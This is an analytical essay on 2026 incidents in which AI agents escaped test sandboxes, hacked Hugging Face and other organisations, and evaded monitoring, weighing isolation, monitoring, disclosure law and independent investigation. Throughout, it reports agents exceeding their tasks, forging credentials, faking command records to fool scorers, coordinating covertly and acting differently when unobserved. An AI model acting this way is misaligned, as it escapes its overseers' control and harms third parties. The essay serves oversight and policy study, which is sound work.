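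Readers can check only part of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, because such know-how is hard to protect, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations.

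### Minor incidents, or only the ones people noticed?

These incidents are arguably less serious than they sound. A police system discarded the false tip, and the Australian prime minister called the direct effects at Medicare minor. Serious misbehaviour also seems to be rare in everyday work. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents across tens of millions of runs. According to IT Brief UK, none of the real runs reached the highest severity level, and about 1,000 (fewer than one in 10,000) triggered a moderate alert. Many of those alerts came from staff trying to provoke the agents.

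METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and was deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user looked more closely. But no agent in the collection had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch every case.

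Monitoring could work only where a company applied it. OpenAI's March figures cover coding by staff, while many of the worst known incidents happened during training and tests, which OpenAI has since brought fully under its monitoring. The October cases also weaken METR's conclusion, because the agents interfered with the monitoring itself. OpenAI caught both cases within weeks, which suggests its newer defences overlap enough to keep working despite some interference.

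OpenAI's monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is good evidence that it catches what a person would notice. This doesn't tell us how much the monitor and employees both missed. An agent that quietly does the wrong thing and hands in a plausible result is likely to get past a busy employee and may get past the monitor for the same reason. METR acknowledges that it relied mostly on public reports and can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

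AI companies sometimes don't disclose incidents involving their agents. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, going back to mid-May. OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI also acknowledged that the industry needed standards for when to disclose such incidents.

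The same pattern appears with AI incidents of all kinds. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Most of those incidents did not involve agents inside labs, and OpenAI has been more open than that average by publishing 19 cases. But a public database can include only what outsiders discovered or what the company chose to disclose.

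These events have done little damage so far, but that is weak evidence that agents rarely misbehave, because OpenAI took months to find cases in its own records. The company has now told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Some of these cases involved agents using the internet in ways nobody intended, rather than break-ins. OpenAI is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which it expects to take months. As plain text, that would be roughly 50 billion novels, so OpenAI will have to use other models to do most of the reading.

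## Is this an IT problem or a safety problem?

When OpenAI discovered on 5 July 2026 that its agents had taken over the package store, its staff cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and blocked the routes the agents had used. The tests were running again two days later. An IT response like this closes the security hole and replaces the credentials so that work can continue.

The response later that month went further. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and locked away the research model's weights. On 25 July they stopped all training and use of that model and models derived from it, and they searched its training records to find out where it had learned this behavior. In a safety response, people also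 ask why the model acted as it did and whether anyone should keep using it.

OpenAI described the incident as both a security problem and a safety problem. Its first announcement called it a "security incident", but by August the company was writing about misalignment and loss of control. It also divided the outside work between CrowdStrike, a security company that checked what the agents had done on the networks, and METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour.

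Whether a company treats these incidents as IT problems or safety problems affects whom it calls when an alert comes in and what those people have the authority to stop. A network engineer can shut down a server but usually can't decide that a model needs retraining.

### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum

An early form of this dispute began with a much simpler break-in. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and copied details about the design of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and appeared to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

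Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on making future AI systems safe, was much more worried about the company's security. He sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking information, but that the memo was a major reason he was fired. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal, and said it had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined.

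No model misbehaved in the 2023 OpenAI breach, so the safety concern was about what a hostile state might do with stolen know-how. OpenAI judged the breach mainly by whether its customers had lost anything, and they had not. Companies often use this test to decide whether to announce a breach, but it gives little weight to the research ideas on the forum. Aschenbrenner later predicted that lab security would become a national concern. Dubach thinks the Hugging Face break-in shows one way this could happen but doesn't prove the whole forecast.

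### Old failures at a new speed

Many security specialists think they already know how to prevent most of what happened in the July attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the techniques as mundane. The agents used credentials that people had left in public, exploited software flaws and moved from one machine to the next, as human intruders do. The recommended defences, which are also familiar, are to isolate anything that runs code, give each account as little access as possible and make credentials expire quickly. On this view, AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't make new kinds of attack possible.

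Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun similarly said in an Associated Press story carried by WTOP that people have attacked computers for as long as the internet has existed. He added that models that can be used for attacks can also be used to analyse threats and build defences.

The extra speed may still be a serious problem. *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) quotes Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia, who thinks AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit while defence hasn't sped up to match. In October, researchers using AI found two flaws about ten years old in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The US cybersecurity agency at first saw no sign that attackers were using them. Five days later it listed both as under attack and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them.

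The specialists are right about the techniques, and OpenAI agrees in its report that the fundamentals of security matter as much as ever. But one of the specialists' reassurances is less convincing now. The Storm Center pointed out that the strongest models solved only about 10% to 20% of the tasks in tests like ExploitGym. In OpenAI's records, its models had found a correct answer at least once for 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 78%. The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI's counts any success by any of its models over many attempts, though a real attacker can also make many attempts.

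### A failure of the model as well

METR and Redwood's investigators didn't dispute that the agents used ordinary techniques. They were more concerned that, as Greenblatt reported, the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. A firewall might have blocked the code, but it wouldn't have corrected the agent's judgment about who could give permission.

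Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents in its September assessment, saying that proper isolation would have prevented them but that Claude should also behave well when other protections fail. It had already seen one of the same faults in a test unrelated to hacking. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices, a practice it had earlier described as unethical. This is strong evidence that the problem is one of safety, because no repair to a sandbox would have prevented the price fixing.

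Anthropic found more evidence by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that models could complete by cheating. The resulting model broke out of simulated sandboxes, tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Isolation could contain the break-outs, but it wouldn't stop the model from giving weapons advice if it were answering the public.

Some people draw much stronger conclusions. Nate Soares said the July attack should be a warning not to make models smarter, and he thinks holding back would probably take global cooperation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that better infrastructure won't be enough, that labs have to fix their training, and that nobody knows how. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents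 as agents improve.

The incidents support the claim that training is part of the problem. They support Soares's remedy less strongly, because it depends on whether labs can fix training before a much more capable model does something similar. Several failures in one summer are a bad sign, but labs may still fix it in time.

### A failure of the company

Joseph Steinberg, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by Lake, objects to treating the model as the culprit. He said that calling the AI an autonomous being "is insane". He thinks the owners of an AI that hacks someone should be criminally responsible, partly because they profit from it.

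This is a good objection to the word "rogue", which makes it sound as though the company had no part in what happened. Dubach points out that people chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions, and the model was only one component of the system. He also thinks the dramatic version draws attention to the wrong protection. A network rule can keep a model inside a boundary even if the model doesn't follow written instructions to stay there.

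But deciding who is responsible doesn't explain what went wrong. OpenAI can be entirely to blame for the July attack and still need to know why its agents ignored the rules of the test. Steinberg's argument is therefore compatible with calling the attack a safety problem, as long as nobody uses that label as an excuse.

### Publicity that flatters the product

Other sceptics doubt the companies' motives for publishing these stories. The Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's first disclosure as marketing until someone independent confirmed it, because a story about a model escaping and hacking a partner also advertises the model. Thickstun had the same suspicion about a company preparing to sell shares.

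Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* was harder on Anthropic. The analyst firm noted that Anthropic's announcement stressed two points: Claude, unlike OpenAI's models, hadn't tried to escape, and the newest Claude model had stopped by itself. One of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was announcing that it had broken into three companies while OpenAI had managed only one.

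The sceptics were right to distrust the framing. In September, Anthropic's own reruns largely undercut its flattering point about its newest model by showing that the model usually carried on. But independent evidence has confirmed that the events happened. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and METR and Redwood later read the agents' records. Google also waited until a newspaper asked, which a company looking for publicity would have little reason to do.

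Even if the companies enjoyed the attention, the break-ins happened, and someone still has to decide how to prevent the next one.

### Would isolation alone have prevented the harm?

The break-ins during tests were mostly an IT problem. Anthropic's four incidents needed an open internet connection, and so did AISI's. If OpenAI had loaded the necessary software into its sandbox in advance and left out the package store, its agents would have lost their main way onto the internet. OpenAI removed the store from its research sandboxes on 20 July, which suggests that the earlier design was convenient but not necessary.

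Steinberg would run all AI tests on air-gapped servers, which have no connection to the internet. This is hard when an outside firm tests a closed model, because the model runs on its developer's computers. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow only one outside connection by default, to the model itself. The developer could remove that connection only by giving the tester a copy of the model's weights, which thieves could then try to steal.

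Sandboxes also leak in ways their designers don't expect. The Storm Center describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT's sandbox for running code. The sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed the lookups that computers use to find websites' addresses. Check Point showed that these lookups could carry data out of the sandbox and commands into it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and nobody has found evidence that attackers used it.

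In April, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and took steps to hide where it was. The agent didn't escape, but it still worked out details its testers meant to keep from it: the institute's name, the identity of the person running the agent, and part of the institute's research timeline.

An air gap would also have kept OpenAI's agents away from the Medicare portal, but it would make an agent useless for most everyday jobs that involve the web.

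### How long can isolation hold?

AISI's result of 1 December 2026 is the best recent evidence on how well network defences withstand the newest models. The institute spent five months building a practice company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions, with 95% confidence.

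Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate sections for office work, administration and research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Nobody had planted a way in, and the models started without login details. They were told only to take control of the research section, and did so partly by inventing techniques and building their own tools.

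GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only in September, so the median run time fell by almost two thirds within a few months.

The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system was responding to the attack. AISI had also disabled some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users, and it didn't use the cloud services that most companies rely on. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first.

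The router mistake makes the hack less impressive, but it's also a warning to labs. AISI had expert help and five months to prepare, and it still left an opening by accident. Labs set up far more test environments, often in a hurry, so they should expect to make similar mistakes.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or get past a capable security team. The test is also better evidence about a lab's internal network than about its sandboxes. A sandbox can be much stricter than a company network, because nobody has to read email or share documents in it. Zero Energy is closer to what an agent would face after escaping from a sandbox into the rest of the company.

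A lab with Zero Energy's defences would therefore have had about 15 hours to stop a typical run, and a little over five to stop the fastest. That is plenty of time if someone is watching, but in July OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until nine days after it began. Isolation can still delay a strong model long enough to matter, but the delay is getting shorter and helps only if a monitor or a person notices the attack in time.

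### Would a better-behaved model have stopped?

AISI's own incident in July allows a rough comparison of models, because AISI gave seven of them the same challenge and open connection. Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five took none in their 44 combined runs. If they had been as likely as Mythos 5 to take unauthorized action, the chance of 44 clean runs would have been about 1 in 30,000.

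The choice of model clearly made a difference, but that doesn't necessarily mean the other models had better judgement, since some may have lacked the skill to get that far. The instructions also varied between runs, and AISI said that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", according to The Record.

OpenAI's records contain better examples of restraint, because the examples come from agents in the same test. Some agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, and a few took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. A capable model can therefore refuse even when hundreds of others are taking part.

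Labs can't yet produce this behaviour reliably, or tell before release whether they have. Anthropic's checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's, partly because its tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The company had been trying for months to remove the causes of such misbehaviour. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed its automatic warnings as false alarms, so some faulty tasks stayed in use too long.

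Good behaviour and good isolation protect most when their failures are independent. Suppose a sandbox is accidentally left open in one run out of 1,000, and the model would misuse an open connection in one run out of 100. If the two failures are independent, harm would occur in one run out of 100,000. Anthropic's incidents were roughly of this kind, since a person had opened the connection by mistake. But at OpenAI the agents opened the way out themselves, so the failures weren't independent. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox is probably also more likely than average to misuse what it finds outside, which would make the combined risk much higher than the product of the two rates.

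### What OpenAI's restart proves

The restart on 7 July came closest to testing the IT response in the real world. OpenAI had made its repairs, but by the early hours of 8 July an agent had reached the internet through a different weakness.

OpenAI's rebuild had also accidentally wiped the agents' message board, but nobody had retrained the research model, which had learned to use such boards. Its agents had a new one by that evening. The rebuild hadn't changed the model's learned behavior, which is the best argument for calling what happened in July a safety problem as well as an IT one.

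This proves that repairing one flaw isn't enough when the agents will look for another. It doesn't prove that isolation can't work, because the new sandbox still depended on the same product, which was still connected to the internet. It also doesn't show that another model would have stayed inside the sandbox, since OpenAI didn't run a controlled comparison.

It may not even show that security staff think about these problems in the wrong way. A company that finds an employee has secretly created administrator accounts suspends the employee's access and finds out what happened, rather than just deleting the accounts and sending the employee back to work. After OpenAI's responders had traced the activity to ExploitGym, the company ran more agents on the same test. That response was incomplete by the ordinary standards for dealing with a dishonest insider.

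A security team can easily miss the possibility that the model itself is the intruder, because it usually thinks of software as something an intruder uses. Treating the incident as a safety problem gives the team a reason to consider that the model may be the intruder, and to ask whether it should keep running before asking whether the server is compromised.

### Can anyone undo the damage?

Companies can repair much of the damage from an ordinary break-in. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, and its published software was clean. But these repairs can be harder than they look. On 13 July, agents copied the key that OpenAI's package store used to approve administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key among files the earlier agents had left behind. They could then make new credentials at any time, so cancelling old ones would not have kept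 them out.

A lab can't recall stolen weights, and it may struggle to repair a model that someone has tampered with. Bad behavior learned in training is sometimes easier to undo. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to please imaginary reviewers, so the company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. This worked only because Anthropic caught the problem early and had kept the copy.

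A breach at an AI lab can leave a fault in the model itself, which the lab may go on copying after it has repaired everything else. That is a stronger reason to call the breach a safety problem than irreversible damage, which isn't enough by itself. A hospital can't make patients' stolen records private again, and people still treat that as an IT problem.

### Does ordinary incident response look at the right evidence?

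Security investigators normally examine network traffic, logins and changed files. This evidence was enough for OpenAI's responders to spot the scanning on 27 June and trace it to a test, and for Hugging Face to reconstruct thousands of actions. But Hugging Face could only guess why the agents had targeted it. METR and Redwood later read the agents' reasoning, which suggested a different main motive from the one Hugging Face had guessed.

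The agents' reasoning was also useful because the record of their actions wasn't entirely reliable. Greenblatt and the METR researchers found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had run one command but made it look as though it had run another. All the cases they saw were small and obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it.

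Future agents may be less open about their reasons. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the models' reasoning in some runs, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasons. A model's answers to questions can also depend on who it thinks will see them. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outsider would see its answers.

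For this reason, Anthropic's reruns were more informative than anything Mythos 5 wrote about itself. Investigators can rerun a model with the evidence changed, which they can't do with a burglary, but a company that treats an incident purely as an IT matter has no reason to try. Studying a model's behaviour is also expensive. The METR and Redwood investigation used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free.

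OpenAI's split between network evidence and model evidence also left a gap. Its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. CrowdStrike's announced role was to check what the models had done. Neither task clearly covered people's decisions to let the test continue on 27 June and to restart it on 7 July, which were probably the most important mistakes. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings. It has since set up alerts that page both researchers and security engineers, so neither group has to realize on its own that it needs the other.

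### What the safety label costs

Talk of misaligned models can make a company's own mistakes harder to see. "The agents escaped" sounds more exciting than "we gave every agent the same credential", but the shared credential was much easier to fix. AISI set a better example when it called its agents' behaviour alarming and admitted that its own test design was partly responsible.

The label can also draw attention away from basic security. Anthropic said that Claude had broken into the first three organizations with simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex flaws. The company had been working hard on security since April and had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it admitted that this work had not covered its tests, especially those run by outside companies. Checking those connections for an hour would have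 prevented more harm than extensive research into Claude's motives.

People who expect AI to misbehave may also see misbehaviour where there is little or none. In October, Anthropic told Axios that a Claude model had got around a paywall to reach vote counts from the state of Georgia. According to Lake, the company later confirmed that the model had not bypassed anything and had used a public website, though nobody had asked it to. Lake also reports that the cryptocurrency an OpenAI agent took in June was on a test network and had little real value. The agent's willingness to take it is still worrying.

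Secrecy is harder to assess. OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It said the limit protected its intellectual property. The investigators said they had disclosed any omission important to their conclusions, and the published report was still unusually detailed. But a lab can call the evidence that makes a safety investigation valuable too sensitive to share, so readers may learn less about a model's behaviour than they would about an ordinary break-in.

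Dropping the safety label wouldn't make companies more open about breaches, because they keep ordinary ones quiet too. OpenAI treated the 2023 forum breach as a conventional security matter, and the public didn't hear about it for more than a year.

It makes sense to do the IT work first because it is cheaper and better understood, and it would have prevented most of the harm so far. But OpenAI did much of that work on 5 and 6 July, and its agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. A lab that finds its own model behind a break-in should therefore keep the model switched off until it has some idea why the model did it, even if its engineers have fixed the server.

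## Isolation, reporting, outside investigation and liability

After the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI deactivated its research model, encrypted the weights and barred its own researchers from using it. That removed the immediate danger, but it also meant nobody could rerun the model to find out what would have stopped it, which Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Most of the changes the labs made that year have similar drawbacks.

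### What OpenAI changed

In July, the package store gave OpenAI's agents both a route to the internet and a place to leave messages. Removing it from the research sandboxes fixed both problems, but staff now have to work out in advance what software each task needs. If they forget something, the task may become impossible, and agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for a way out. Stricter isolation could therefore lead to more escape attempts unless someone also checks that the agents can do their work.

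OpenAI has also planned independent layers of protection. High-risk runs get no direct or indirect route to the internet. At most, they can use a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Other research projects can get access to live pages only case by case. The agents' code runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Separate network controls surround the sandbox and the wider cluster of machines, and nothing running inside should be able to change them. In July, agents got past the network controls through a single compromised service, the package store.

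The new monitoring rules address the decision of 27 June, when staff saw agents misusing the store and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects people who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody responds, and a tool to halt every run of a particular agent or task. In July, responders took hours to begin stopping the test and missed one version of the model for days.

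False alarms interrupt work. In a test with 30,000 agents, a monitor that raised a false alarm on one agent in 1,000 would raise 30 of them. Checking them would take 15 hours at half an hour each, and a reviewer who has dismissed many false alarms may check the next one less carefully.

OpenAI's incident plan will treat unauthorized cooperation between agents as a possible reason to alert senior staff, and will specify who can approve a restart. The company had neither rule when it resumed the tests on 7 July. These rules are easier to introduce than the other changes and may prove more useful.

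### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July because it didn't know how many had an open internet connection. While they were stopped, it couldn't measure how well its newest models could hack. It then set requirements for testing firms to meet before running an unreleased model without its hacking safeguards, including the default limit of one outside connection. This addresses the misunderstanding with Irregular.

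AISI also decided to run future tests without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. When its researchers told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often as before. For that model, at least, cutting off internet access is safer than relying on explaining the situation to it more clearly.

Both decisions make the tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet to look things up and download tools, so a model may seem less capable without it. A sealed network may also look more artificial, and the models in these incidents often excused their actions by deciding that their surroundings were fake. This will make it harder to study how a model behaves when it believes a target is real.

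In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That would have prevented the false tip to the Philadelphia police. But Anthropic now has to test Claude on imitation websites, while customers use it on live ones, which change constantly and sometimes break.

Anthropic also slowed its training twice. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including the one at AISI. In November it postponed the start of training for its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most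 sensitive models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without knowing how serious they were, outsiders can't tell whether the company had been careless or had just started looking properly. It is replacing some outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. This reduces the danger from supply-chain attacks and from flaws like those in OpenAI's package store, although in-house software has flaws too, and fewer outsiders look for them.

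Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. For a lab three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay uses up almost half the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on its developers' choices. He wants laws that would require risk assessments before training and let regulators block a model. Such laws would also make Anthropic's competitors bear costs that it now bears voluntarily, so it has a commercial reason to want them, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

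### What the law requires companies to report

A lab can make all these changes and still tell no one when they fail. Three sets of rules now cover reporting, and they differ most in their definition of an incident.

| Rules | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |
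| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; five for a cybersecurity breach |

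SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most computing-intensive models. As signed in 2025, it covers death or injury resulting from unauthorized access to a model's weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is covered only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

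The July break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception rule could apply. There is a reasonable case that it does, because an agent used a forged credential to become an administrator of the package store, others falsified parts of their own records, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, showed little sign of trying to deceive people and never came close to causing a catastrophe. If it is this unclear whether the law covers the best-documented incident of its kind, companies will easily decide that it doesn't cover smaller ones.

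SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A lab could therefore discover that a foreign intelligence service had copied a leading model and not have to file an incident report. California regularly receives summaries of large developers' assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and these might mention such a theft. The law also exempts incident reports from the state's public records act, so the public might never see them.

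New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, so it didn't apply in July. Whether the amended definition would cover the July break-in is about as uncertain as under California's law. The legislature's original version was broader. It covered a model acting without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That definition fits the break-in much better and would probably have covered it, but giving it up made the law easier for companies to follow.

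The EU's code of practice fits best because it expressly makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if no one is hurt. Companies sign the code voluntarily, but the law also requires developers of the most advanced models sold in the EU to report serious incidents. OpenAI, which signed the code, realized on 20 July that its agents were behind the break-in, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. If the takeover of OpenAI's package store also counted as a serious breach, the deadline for reporting it would have been 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

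OpenAI may also be exempt under the EU's AI Act, which generally doesn't cover research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already on sale. The European Commission couldn't have fined the company at the time anyway, because its enforcement powers over such models began on 2 August.

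All of these deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or realizes that its model was involved. OpenAI took more than two months to notice its agent's cryptocurrency payment, and no deadline would have started before then. A company that rarely searches its records will therefore have less to report than one that searches thoroughly. Regulators could also require companies to search their records.

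Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary", as quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In the United States, that is nearly true for incidents that hurt nobody. He supports two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

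### Six days at OpenAI

The public had no investigator to send, so it depended on OpenAI to invite one. OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July. The three investigators were supposed to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 15 August, for two days each time, because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their early drafts.

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method less likely to turn up agents that had stayed out of the attack. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen based on whether the agent had used the main message board. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't understand how the agents had organized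 themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account might have been badly wrong.

The investigators could read the records only in OpenAI's offices. They couldn't run the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and had to ask the company for any further data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. There was so much material that they needed AI models to get through it, but Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the models were "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents they were analysing.

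The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt and his colleagues answered seven questions about it, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was worth asking, though the answer could also shift some blame to people outside the company. The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI addressed the role of training in its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

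Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, but he told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure revealed more about how serious the incident was. He has a strong point, since those agents reached the credentials for the company's security monitoring.

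### METR's case for independent investigations

METR wants companies to record every incident in which an agent clearly acts against its developers' or users' intentions, and to let outsiders lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also train versions of a model without some of the data to see what caused the problem. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

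The main argument for outside investigation is that companies misjudge their own incidents. OpenAI apparently got its agents' motive wrong, and Anthropic's first judgement of its models was wrong. Anthropic also found its fourth incident while gathering records for METR, so the prospect of an outside investigation had already improved its search.

Companies object that their records contain valuable secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, replied in The Indian Express that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers care just as much about their intellectual property. The comparison is useful, but METR can investigate an AI company only if the company invites it, whereas aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator.

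This dependence can affect what investigators write. In their report, METR and Redwood acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that the writers worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The writers said these concerns had influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this. An investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't depend on being invited back.

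Deep access also makes investigators targets, since a thief who can't get into a well-guarded lab may try its investigators instead. In March 2026, someone stole a key METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it now works with several labs' secrets.

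### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more time than OpenAI did. METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents in Irregular's exercises initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms avoid the narrow time limits that Shlegeris criticized.

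Anthropic's older terms were much stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it removed nothing. However, the public might not know about a review that a company had vetoed, so published reviews may give too favourable a picture.

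In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own risk assessment staff, including company computers and office space. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, with limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of how the models work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so evaluators will examine the evidence and share their conclusions.

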